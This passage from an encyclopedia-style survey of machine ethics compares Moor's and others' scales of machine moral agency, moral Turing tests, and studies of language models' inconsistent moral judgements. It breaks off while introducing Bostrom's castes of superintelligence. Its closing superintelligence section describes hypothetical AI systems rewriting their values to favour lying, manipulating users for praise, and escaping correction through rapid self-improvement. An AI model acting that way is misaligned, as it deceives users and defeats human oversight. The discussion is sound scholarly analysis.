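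The autopilot shows that the two scales don't match. Moor classes it as an implicit agent because its designers built in the safety limits. Wallach and Allen put it in the region of functional morality because it has a lot of autonomy, though little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx is in the same region because it is sensitive to ethical considerations, though it can only give advice. A machine can therefore reach functional morality largely through its autonomy, whereas more autonomy would not make an autopilot an explicit agent on Moor's scale. The boundary between operational and functional morality is also rather vague. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's view that the most advanced machines of the time had only operational morality, which is hard to reconcile with putting autopilots in the functional region.

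### Misselhorn's axes

Misselhorn also uses two axes, but hers are autonomy, in the operational sense, and intelligence. She uses them to rank all sorts of agents, including animals, people, groups and some machines.

A chess program is an agent on this account because it takes in the position, works out which moves the rules permit, and picks one that suits its objective. Misselhorn rejects the objection that the programmers really make the decisions, arguing that they can't predict or control the program's moves once it is running and that it plays far better than they do.

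The chess program is not a moral agent, however, and improving its play wouldn't make it one. A machine's position on Misselhorn's axes therefore isn't enough to make it a moral agent. Its actions must also result from processing moral information. Wallach and Allen make ethical sensitivity one of their axes, so it can vary by degree, as autonomy does. An advantage of Misselhorn's arrangement is that it shows a machine can be very clever and very independent without having any morality.

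Her example of a machine that meets the further condition is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. In her view, it has a basic form of functional moral agency. It isn't responsible for what it does, because it lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality. She regards agency without responsibility as the central mark of AI systems.

Misselhorn also thinks that the chatbot's moral agency depends on people. Suppose the human race died out while the chatbot kept running. Nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen as an offer of help, and she says it would then no longer be a moral agent. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be one. But the chatbot would have lost the people it helps as well as the people who interpret it, so it may still be a moral agent that simply has no one to help.

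### Hubig's three types of autonomy

The philosopher Christoph Hubig distinguishes three types of autonomy by what an agent is free to choose. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, summarises them roughly as follows.

| Type | What the agent can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Choose the means to a given objective | A driver-assistance system |
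| Strategic | Choose or rank objectives within a general framework of goals | A self-driving car that takes a longer route because of traffic |
| Moral | Recognise a principle as a reason for its own action | A person |

Even a clockwork mouse is autonomous in the operational sense, but Hubig's "operational autonomy" is narrower. His concept of moral autonomy is close to Kant's.

Richter holds that machines can reach only the operational and strategic types of autonomy. He argues that a machine can be described completely by what it would do under various conditions, for example that a car would have taken the motorway if the traffic had been lighter. Describing a person also requires words like "commitment" and "entitlement". A driver who promises to be home by six has taken on an obligation, and her family can hold her to it even if she was never likely to keep it. Richter argues that no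 description of what something would do can replace such words. Moral autonomy builds on strategic autonomy, since an agent must rank and revise its goals to make a moral judgement, but it is a different kind of status rather than a greater degree of the same ability.

Machines without moral autonomy can still make choices that matter morally. Richter discusses an implant that records brain activity and automatically stimulates the brain to treat depression. A patient at a funeral has good reason to be sad, but the implant may respond as it would to her illness. Richter classes the implant's choices as strategic and thinks they threaten the patient's own moral autonomy, because she may no longer understand why she feels as she does. He would like the implant to ask her first, though he admits this would be impractical if it had to ask several times a day.

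Hubig's scheme has no separate category for Moor's explicit agents. A robot that weighs a patient's health against her wishes is ranking objectives within a framework that people gave it, so it would presumably count as strategic, like the car that avoids a traffic jam. This may satisfy someone who cares most about the difference between persons and machines, but it leaves out the most useful distinction for an engineer comparing machines.

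### A fire alarm and a car

The distinction that matters most for engineers is between implicit and explicit agents. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree. Formosa and Ryan also expect cases where the line is unclear.

*Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) defines a moral machine as one whose computations involve representations of values. People must intend these representations to reflect morality and to produce moral behaviour, either by the machine or by people who follow its guidance. A fire alarm isn't a moral machine, although people approve of what it does, because it contains no representation of value. A self-driving car that has to choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children is a moral machine because,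 according to Kenward and Sinclair, it must use values derived from human morality to make the choice.

The "must" is too strong. Suppose engineers give one car a number for the importance of each kind of person, and the car adds up the numbers on each side before it steers. They then work out the answer for every combination of people the car could meet and store only those answers in a second car. The second car looks up "three adults on the left, two children on the right" and finds "left". It behaves exactly as the first car does, but it contains no values. By Kenward and Sinclair's definition, the first car is a moral machine and the second is more like a fire alarm, because its engineers made all the moral decisions in advance.

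The definition therefore concerns a machine's internal workings, and observers who saw only the two cars' behaviour could not tell them apart. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the difference would show up as soon as the cars met something missing from the list, such as a horse and rider. Engineers could extend the first car by adding one number, while the second would need a new set of answers.

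It can also be hard to tell whether a machine represents a value at all. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the lane with fewer, because this will maximise total happiness and that is the right thing to do. They classify it as a simple Level 3a agent that engineers could probably build today. But a program that compares two counts and steers toward the smaller one could work the same way with traffic cones, so the reasoning about happiness may exist only in the engineer's mind. To be an explicit agent, the car would need an internal representation of happiness or harm that affected its decision, for example by making it treat a broken leg as less serious than a death.

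### An insulin monitor and a care robot

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) consider how hard the ethical problems are that a machine has to solve. They define reasoning broadly, as any processing that solves a problem, so a machine can reason without being conscious. Ethical reasoning is reasoning that solves ethical problems. The difficulty with this definition is that almost any decision that affects someone can look like an ethical problem.

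Their answer begins with the example of a machine that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video, and offers them insulin when the level reaches a fixed threshold. The machine's decisions have serious consequences for the patients. Inferring blood sugar from video is very hard, but that difficulty is factual. The ethical task is trivial because the machine only has to apply one unambiguous rule.

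Cave and colleagues discuss a care robot, based on work by Anderson and colleagues, that has to learn when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect her wishes. If she refuses her medicine, the robot might accept the refusal, remind her later or insist. It infers a rule from examples, and finding one that balances the two duties adequately is a significant ethical problem. Cave and colleagues see a spectrum from trivial to significant problems and don't think a sharp line is necessary.

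Judging ethical reasoning by its difficulty works well for the insulin monitor, whose designers settled the ethical question when they chose the threshold. The care robot is more puzzling because it solves the hard problem during training. Suppose it learns the rule "insist only if missing a dose would cause serious harm within a day" and from then on applies that fixed rule, much as the monitor does. An engineer could copy the rule into a second robot that never learned anything. By this standard, neither robot does much ethical reasoning on the ward, although the first did a good deal in training.

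Cave and colleagues measure difficulty relative to the machine's resources and inputs. A more powerful machine would find the same problem easier, and so would apparently reason about ethics to a less significant degree while giving the same answer. This is odd, because people don't usually think less of someone's moral judgement when she sees at once what to do.

The test of representation and the test of difficulty agree about some machines and disagree about others.

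| Machine | Does it represent values? | Does it solve a significant ethical problem? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire alarm | No | No |
| Insulin monitor | No | No |
| Car that adds up a number for each person | Yes | Hardly, since people chose the numbers |
| Care robot while learning | Yes | Yes |
| Care robot with a copied rule | Yes, if the rule refers to harm or wishes | Hardly |

Moor defines an explicit agent as one that has general principles and adjusts or interprets them to fit different situations. The car that adds up numbers has a principle of a sort but can't adjust it, so it seems to fall between implicit and explicit agents. This supports Moor's suspicion that the difference is sometimes one of degree. It also suggests that "explicit" covers two abilities that engineers could build separately.

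### Behaving ethically and reasoning about ethics

Cave and colleagues make a more basic objection to Moor's scheme: the word "ethical" changes its meaning between levels. In "implicit ethical agent" it means behaving in accordance with ethics, and the opposite is an unethical machine, such as a cash machine built to steal customers' bank details. In "explicit ethical agent" it means being concerned with ethics, and the opposite is an amoral machine, such as a car that has seatbelts but can't reason about which safety features it should have.

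A machine can behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics, as an ordinary cash machine does, and it can also reason about ethics and behave badly. Suppose the care robot learns from the records of an understaffed nursing home, where nurses nearly always forced patients to take their pills because they had no time to persuade them. The robot would represent both duties and infer a rule for balancing them, but by following that rule it would override almost every refusal. It ranks well above the cash machine on the test of difficulty, but most patients would rather deal with something as limited and reliable as the cash machine.

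Moor describes unethical impact agents and unethical implicit agents, such as the spam zombie, so he could reply that he never assumed machines were good. But he gives no example of an unethical explicit agent, and his definition makes one hard to imagine, since explicit agents make "sensitive determinations" and find "reasonable resolutions" when principles conflict. The nursing-home robot does neither, yet it is more than an implicit agent. Moor's scheme needs a category for machines that, like many people, reason about ethics badly.

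Cave and colleagues would replace Moor's kinds with three separate questions: whether a machine's behaviour is ethically acceptable (which they call being ethically aligned), whether the machine can reason about ethics, and whether it has moral responsibilities or rights. They avoid the word "agent" because it suggests that the machine might have rights and responsibilities before anyone has argued for them. They think the main reason to build machines that can reason about ethics is that this might make their behaviour more acceptable. Whether it does is an empirical question, which Moor's ranking tends to obscure by treating the explicit agent as simply more ethical than the implicit one.

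### Where language models fit

Moor considered computers' lack of common-sense knowledge the most serious objection to ethical robots. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, have removed much of that objection. They belong to both of his lower kinds of ethical agent. They have an ethical impact because people act on their advice, and they have a built-in safety feature, much like the withdrawal limit on a cash machine, because developers train them to refuse some dangerous requests.

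Whether language models are explicit agents is disputed. Suppose a woman asks a model what to say to her father, who has dementia and keeps asking where his late wife is. The model may point out that honesty and kindness conflict here, ask how he reacts to the news, and suggest talking about his wife without announcing her death again. If the woman says he gets angry when people avoid the question, the model can change its advice. This closely resembles adjusting general principles to fit a situation, and the father's case is a significant ethical problem by the standard of Cave and colleagues. Formosa and Ryan think a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially a Level 3 agent if it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. Language models also seem closer to 3b than to 3a because they cover such a wide range of moral subjects, although Formosa and Ryan thought general-purpose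 moral machines were still distant.

The case against counting a language model as an explicit agent is that it may write about honesty without honesty playing any part in how it reached its answer. Formosa and Ryan, following Anderson and Anderson, require an explicit agent to represent ethics explicitly and act on that knowledge. Nobody writes a list of duties into a language model's network. Whatever it has learned about honesty is spread across billions of numbers, and it is hard to find out which of them produced a given piece of advice.

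Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence mainly by asking it to justify its decisions. Justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be evidence of competence in that area. This test was sensible for the robots he had in mind, but it is weaker for language models because they learn from text full of moral arguments. A model could produce a persuasive justification for almost any answer, including one it had reached in some other way, as people also do. A better check is to change a morally relevant detail of the case, then an irrelevant one, and see which change alters the answer.

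The dispute also depends on which of Moor's definitions one uses. In 2007 he said that an explicit agent would have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. Language models often meet that condition. Similarly, Allen and colleagues describe the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. But acting "as if" can't be enough by itself. Moor points out that people explain a word processor's behavior by saying that it believes they should use different spellings. By the same reasoning, someone could say that a cash machine believes in honesty, and every implicit agent would count as explicit. Unlike a cash machine, a language model can respond to moral considerations its developers never anticipated, which is probably the best reason to call it an explicit agent, at least in the weak sense.

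A model's position on Wallach and Allen's axes depends on what people let it do. A model that only answers questions in a chat window resembles MedEthEx, with considerable ethical sensitivity and little autonomy. If a hospital lets the same model rearrange operations without asking anyone, its autonomy increases greatly but its sensitivity stays the same. In both cases it falls within functional morality. Misselhorn would presumably agree, since a language model can do what her crisis chatbot does. Kenward and Sinclair's definition also includes machines that only guide people, but it requires representations that someone intended to reflect morality. A model may have learned its representation of fairness from novels and online arguments, without anyone intending it, before its developers began to train it on values they chose.

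Hubig's scheme gives the lowest placement. Richter would put a language model no higher than the strategic type, even if it wrote "I recognise honesty as a reason for my action", because he thinks machines can't attribute that recognition to themselves. He also says that nobody can tell from a person's words or deeds whether she is acting for moral reasons, and that people acknowledge one another as moral beings without any criterion to check. If that is right, neither fluent moral talk nor any failure in behaviour can prove whether a model has moral autonomy. The case for excluding machines then has to rest on Richter's claim about self-attribution, which most people who build language models could neither confirm nor refute.

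## Whether machines can reach full moral agency

Many philosophers, including Richter, think that every machine lacks something a full moral agent needs, but they disagree about what it is. The usual candidates are consciousness, intention, free will and responsiveness to moral reasons. For example, before blaming a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug, people might ask whether she was aware of what she was doing, meant to give him that drug, could have done otherwise, and would have stopped if someone had told her it would hurt him.

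Moor requires consciousness, intentionality and free will for full moral agency. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (Hew, 2014) surveys other positions. Kenneth Himma requires consciousness. Bernd Stahl thinks that machines have no intentions because they are not conscious in the human sense, and no freedom because their hardware and software determine what they do. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn require intentionality, and Deborah Johnson requires mental states such as intending to act. Robert Sparrow and Steve Torrance also require the ability to suffer. Sparrow does so because he thinks others must be able to punish a responsible agent.

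Stahl's point about freedom may also rule out human responsibility, since the brain may be as deterministic as a computer. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza put less weight on whether a person could have done otherwise. Roughly, they hold her responsible if she acted from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons, including moral ones. A machine might respond to moral reasons even if nobody ever settles whether it is conscious. Consciousness is not enough for moral responsibility, because most people think cats are conscious but don't hold them morally responsible for killing birds.

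### Hew's argument

Hew looks for a condition that people can check without first explaining the mind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is worthy of praise or blame for what it does.
2. A mousetrap is worthy of neither, because it only follows rules that people gave it.
3. The same is true of any machine if outside humans supplied all its rules, or supplied whatever supplied the rules, however many steps back.
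4. Every machine that engineers can foreseeably build is like this.
5. So no such machine is a moral agent, and people keep all the responsibility for what it does.

To apply premise 3, one traces a system's rules back to their sources. A mousetrap's rules come directly from the people who designed and set it. A spam filter's rules may come from a learning program, whose own rules come from a programmer. If every such chain ends with people outside the system, the system is not a moral agent. An adult human passes this test because Hew counts her among the suppliers of her own rules, so one chain keeps returning to her and never ends. The argument therefore doesn't rule her out as a moral agent, but it doesn't prove that she is one either.

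Hew anticipates the objection that some machines learn. He replies that learning changes what the filter does, but the program that makes the changes stays as the programmer wrote it. He makes a similar argument about programs that evolve by trial and selection, because a person specifies how the candidates vary and which ones survive. He thinks neural networks might be an exception, since their units could set rules for one another, but not if humans determine the network's settings by training it.

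Premise 4 holds up fairly well for today's learning systems. People wrote most of the text from which language models learn, and engineers wrote the training programs. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, but a fixed program still adjusted the network after its games.

Premise 3 is weaker. A robot that learns to walk by falling over gets much of its information from the floor. If the floor counts as a source of its rules, some chains don't end with a human and the robot passes the test. If only the learning program counts, it is unclear why humans pass, because nobody designs the way her own brain learns. A person can change her habits and opinions, but a learning machine also changes its behavior based on what it did before. The clearest difference between them is in origin rather than ability, since evolution produced her way of learning and engineers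 produced the machine's.

If a company built an exact copy of an adult woman, cell by cell, the copy would think and feel as the original does. Yet she would seem to fail Hew's test for moral agency on her first morning, because outside humans supplied everything in her. Some philosophers think that a person's history matters in this way, but they need an argument for it. The mousetrap example doesn't provide one, because a mousetrap also lacks consciousness, intentions and any understanding of mice, which are other reasons not to blame it.

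Hew accepted that a machine could pass his test by rewriting the mechanism that supplies its rules until nothing of the human original remained, but he considered this beyond foreseeable technology. It is easier to imagine now that language models can write programs, including programs for training other models. But a delivery robot that replaced the last of its original learning program overnight would pass Hew's test in the morning without understanding any better why it shouldn't run people over. His test therefore seems to measure something other than what makes an agent blameworthy.

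### Floridi and Sanders's functional account

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders do not require consciousness for moral agency. They say an agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside trigger; and adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules by which it operates. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer takes into account.

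Whether a machine appears to adapt can depend on how it is observed. An example is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stands for a position and contains coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. If the machine loses, he removes the beads it used, and if it wins, he adds more of the same colours. Someone who watches a single game sees no adaptation, but over a hundred games they would see the machine improve. The operator's instructions contain only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

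Hew would look at the instructions, and he would find something like them behind every learning machine. Floridi and Sanders would reply that the right level of description depends on its purpose. They have a point, because a person described only as a collection of molecules also follows fixed laws, but nobody considers that the natural level for discussing her character.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. A learning spam filter that deletes a hospital's email about a cancer test could therefore be one. They call such a program accountable because it is the source of the harm, but not responsible in a way that would justify blame. People can still modify or delete the program in response.

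According to Hew, Johnson and Keith Miller object that Floridi and Sanders would have to find a level of abstraction at which being moral can be defined. The spam filter, for example, meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria without taking any moral consideration into account, so it is no closer than a cash machine to moral agency as Himma or Moor understood it. The functional account is useful for tracing a harm to its source, but it counts machines as moral agents largely because it sets weaker requirements for moral agency.

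### Whether anyone could tell

Mark Coeckelbergh argues that if moral agency requires consciousness, nobody can judge whether a machine deserves praise, because nobody can establish that it is free and conscious. David Gunkel also points out that consciousness is hard to assess.

People cannot observe one another's consciousness, but they can reasonably infer it because other humans have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history. A language model resembles people mainly in what it writes, and it learned to write about pain and regret from people who had felt them. A moving description of remorse is therefore weak evidence that the model feels any. A model's denial that it is conscious is also weak evidence, because developers can train it to say so.

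This makes consciousness a hard condition to use, though it doesn't show that machines lack consciousness or that moral agency doesn't require it. Coeckelbergh suggests that people may give a "virtual" responsibility to machines that appear sufficiently like them. But manufacturers can design appearances, and Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people already tend to treat robots as responsible agents when the robots clearly aren't. Hew would rather start by asking whether outside humans determine everything the machine does, and consider further conditions only if they don't.

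### The moral Turing test

It is easier to test how closely a machine approximates human moral judgement than whether it is a full moral agent. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the conversation is about morality. Because judges might recognise the machine by its better answers, the three also proposed a comparative version in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if judges don't rate its answers below the person's. By 2005, Allen and other colleagues had dropped the moral Turing test as a criterion for genuine moral agency because of the disputes over Turing's original.

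In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4. They described ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked 68 undergraduates and GPT-4 why each was or wasn't wrong. They then paired a highly rated student answer to each question with GPT-4's first answer and showed the pairs to American adults. Their analysis included 286 of these adults.

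Before they knew that a computer was involved, these judges rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, though no more compassionate. The median overall score was 1.4 on a scale from −10 (always preferring the student) to 10 (always preferring the computer), which indicates a modest preference for the computer's answers. After the researchers told them about the computer, 80% of the judges correctly identified its answers more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, although its higher ratings meant it passed the comparative one.

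Neither result shows much about moral agency. About 70% of the judges mentioned length as a difference between the answers, and as many mentioned word choice, so the computer may have failed because of its style. It passed the comparative test against short answers from students, and the judges couldn't question either side. A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues used a stronger comparison, an expert ethicist, and participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly higher, as *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports.

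Judges' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people answers from humans and from two versions of GPT-3.5, and paid them for each source they identified correctly. Participants were right 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. In dilemmas like whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed with the newer model's answers more than with the human ones. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Both models were several years old, so the detection rates may not apply to current ones.

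### Consistency and wording

A model can match people's verdicts on average while its individual answers depend on irrelevant details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave a small version of Meta's Llama 2 up to 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group of people or another. Earlier research had used such choices to test whether models favour the young or the old, or passengers or pedestrians. When they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Some of the invalid answers were explanations that people would die either way, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle.

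Some models newer than Llama 2 have a similar problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of moral wrongs. Someone who thinks cruelty is worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than disrespect, should also think cruelty is worse than disrespect. If they instead choose disrespect as worse than cruelty, no ranking can have produced their choices.

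The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, were given pairs of acts that violated different values, such as loyalty or fairness, and chose which act was morally worse. There were six sets of acts, from severe to mild, and each model saw every set with the options in both orders, which made 60 tests. In 36 of them, the model's choices loosely fitted a single ranking: for every pair, more often than not, the model chose the act the ranking placed as worse. In only 8 tests did the model follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the pattern of results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst wrong to ranking it as the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but its results still changed in half of its comparisons.

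Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its tests. For four of the five models, this produced a clear ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, like most people's rankings, but it matched the results of none of the individual tests. A doctor who consults a model usually asks once, in one wording, so the average doesn't help her, even if one could defend it as the model's real preference with the effects of wording cancelled out.

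An important limit of the experiment is that it used the probabilities of each model's first word, before the model could reason. Reasoning may help, but *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which gave trolley problems to 14 models, found that explicit prompts to reason often made them both more decisive and more ethically divergent. People's moral choices also shift with the order and framing of the options, so the difference between models and humans is one of degree.

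In real situations, a machine also has to work out which facts are morally relevant. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard short cases, but several did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts among irrelevant details. This is a serious weakness for a care robot, which has to notice that a quiet patient has stopped eating before it can consider what to do.

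Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examine MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. They point out that the models wrote essays, which can be good without mentioning everything on a checklist. So they had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and an AI judge assessed how much of the philosophers' checklists these covered. The table compares this coverage with the models' essay scores.

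| Model | Coverage by the model's checklist | Score for the model's essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models, like the Llama and Mistral models here, can recognise most of what matters in these cases. But when a small model does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the test may be too easy, since a long enough list will include most of what a philosopher thought of. They accept that a checklist measures a model's knowledge, and an essay its ability to organise that knowledge into a sound answer. A moral agent needs that ability, and the small models are well behind in it.

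### Reaching a verdict for moral reasons

Even perfect agreement with human verdicts would not show how a machine reached its own. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to measuring competence the facsimile problem, in which a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. A student who has memorised past exam papers can get full marks in the same way.

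*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more obstacles that Haas and colleagues raise: moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without holding any of them. Asking a model for its reasons hasn't solved the problem yet. According to *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), a review by Snoswell and colleagues found that studies of models' justifications typically check features such as consistency or collect subjective ratings, but don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

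Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that judging for moral reasons just means making judgements that depend on those reasons in the right way. Such judgements change when the morally relevant facts change, but not when only the labels do. A machine that met this standard across a wide range of cases, including ones unlike its training data, would be judging for moral reasons whatever it was made of, and people have no better evidence than this about each other's reasons.

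This is a good answer to the claim that no behaviour could count as evidence. It also sets a standard that current models often fail to meet. A model that changes its verdict because the options have swapped places isn't responding to moral reasons, even by the functionalist's definition.

The standard objection to functionalism is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand them, so Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

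The dispute is sharper over moral emotions than over moral judgements. Ronald Arkin has designed a counterpart of guilt for military robots. It rises when a robot does more damage than expected, and the higher it rises, the more it restricts the robot's weapons. This does some of what guilt does in a soldier, and Formosa and Ryan think such equivalents could give a machine the practical benefits of emotion without any feeling. But a victim's family who want a soldier to be sorry probably want more than a restriction on his weapons. If full moral agency includes the ability to feel remorse, testing a machine's behaviour can't establish that it is a full moral agent.

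### Whether to build artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) see no good reason to aim for artificial moral agents, whatever machines can achieve. They use the term for robots whose moral reasoning goes beyond questions of safety.

One argument against requiring machines to reason morally is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, and the human operator decides what to do. A machine doesn't need moral reasoning just because it could harm someone, since a kettle could too. For most dangerous machines, people add a safety feature, such as the sensor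 on a lift door, or limit where the machine can be used. AlphaGo's moves are unpredictable but harm nobody, because it only plays Go.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to promote moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because the public will come to trust moral machines. They doubt that building such machines would teach anyone much about human morality, since ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Until machine ethicists offer better reasons for building them, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

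Formosa and Ryan agree that a kettle only needs to be safe, but they think safety is sometimes not enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm won't rescue someone from a river. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. A care robot has to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse her pills. Formosa and Ryan would use artificial moral agents in situations like these, but only if referring the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

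Formosa and Ryan also doubt that restricting where machines work will always be practical. Robbins proposed "envelopment", which means giving a machine its own controlled space, as a dishwasher has. For self-driving cars, this would mean special zones without pedestrians or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that everyone outside the zones would be left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that an animal could still get in.

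The two sides also disagree about a car that won't start if its driver has been drinking. In the example, a woman who has been drinking with her partner runs to the car when he becomes violent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what the car should do. Formosa and Ryan answer that the simple car already has a fixed response, which is to leave her there, and that a car able to consider her situation might do better. This seems right, although drunk drivers would also report many false emergencies to such a car.

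Formosa and Ryan show that "make it safe" is an incomplete instruction when people's interests conflict. But their proviso about referring decisions to a person excludes many of their own examples, since a care robot can usually call a nurse about a refused pill, and a hospital with a robot triage nurse will normally have human ones too. In emergencies lasting seconds, designers can often set the priorities beforehand, which is closer to what van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. Their proposed moratorium looks dated, however, because companies already sell language models that will discuss ethics with anyone who asks.

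Formosa and Ryan mainly defend explicit agents, so their case doesn't depend on full moral agency. They accept that if someone built a conscious machine with free will, it would be wrong to use it as a slave. They don't consider this a reason against building one, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason against having them. But parents don't usually have children to get a job done, whereas a hospital buys a care robot to lift patients every night, and a full moral agent could have good reasons to refuse.

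## Superintelligent decision makers

The scales of Moor and of Wallach and Allen both end with the normal adult human. If a superintelligence surpassed people in moral judgement too, they couldn't rank it just by how closely it resembled them. An Athenian of the fourth century BC who tested a machine's morals against his own might have marked it down for objecting to slavery, and a modern examiner could make the same kind of mistake without noticing.

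People may also be unable to check whether the machine's decisions are right. Chess programs already play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain, but the results of their games show how well they play. Most moral decisions have no comparable measure of success. If a superintelligent adviser told a government to close a hospital for reasons that nobody could follow, officials might not know even ten years later whether the advice had been wise.

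### Four assumptions about ordinary machines

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, argue that machine ethics relies on features of ordinary machines that a superintelligence may lack. They begin with Gary Drescher's distinction between two kinds of machine. A situation-action machine has rules for responding to particular stimuli. A choice machine has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

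A robot lifeguard whose only rule is to dive in whenever someone lies still on the bottom of the pool would save drowning swimmers, although nothing in it represents the goal of saving lives. But if the staff drained the pool and a cleaner lay down on the bottom to reach a pipe, the robot would dive on top of him.

A choice machine would consider the consequences of its actions. Suppose its utility function assigns −100 to a death and −1 to an unnecessary rescue, and a swimmer on the bottom has a one in ten chance of drowning unless the machine dives. Waiting then has an expected utility of −10, and diving has −0.9 if the rescue always works, so the machine dives. When the pool is empty, it predicts that diving would hurt the cleaner, so it does not dive. But its conduct is only as good as its utility function. If that function penalized only drownings, the machine's best plan might be to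 lock everyone out of the pool.

Many machines lie between these extremes. Shulman and colleagues think much of machine ethics tends towards the situation-action end, because it relies on certain facts staying fixed.

Existing machines can't alter their own architecture. A superintelligence might be able to, so it would need goals that it didn't want to rewrite. A machine that valued honesty only because honest machines got more work might delete that value once lying got it more work.

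Machine ethicists also assume that people will be more powerful than machines and can use that power to make them cooperate. Threats would not work on a machine that could impose its preferences by force, so it would have to want the same outcomes as people, and want them for their own sake.

Engineers can test an ordinary machine in conditions close to those in which it will work. But as a machine becomes more capable, what it knows and what it can gain also change, so motives that once made it behave well may later make it dangerous. For example, a weak machine that seeks its users' praise can get it only by being helpful, while a much stronger one might get more by manipulating them.

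The last assumption, that design will be gradual and leave plenty of opportunity for supervision, could fail because people can copy software onto any suitable hardware. A single machine that was good at AI research could soon become billions of copies, each improving the next generation. During this process, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, a machine might become far more powerful before anyone had corrected its goals.

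Shulman and colleagues conclude that designers would need something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. They admit that this is hard, partly because people can't identify the causes of their own moral intuitions by introspection. They don't discuss the risk that a choice machine with slightly wrong values would pursue them resourcefully in every new situation. The rigid lifeguard hurts one cleaner but can't do much else, so choice machines are the better option only if someone gets the values right.

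### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Designers could also limit what a superintelligence decides. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes four "castes" of AI. *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, two discussions from an online reading group on the book, describe them roughly as follows.

| Caste | What it does | What people still decide |
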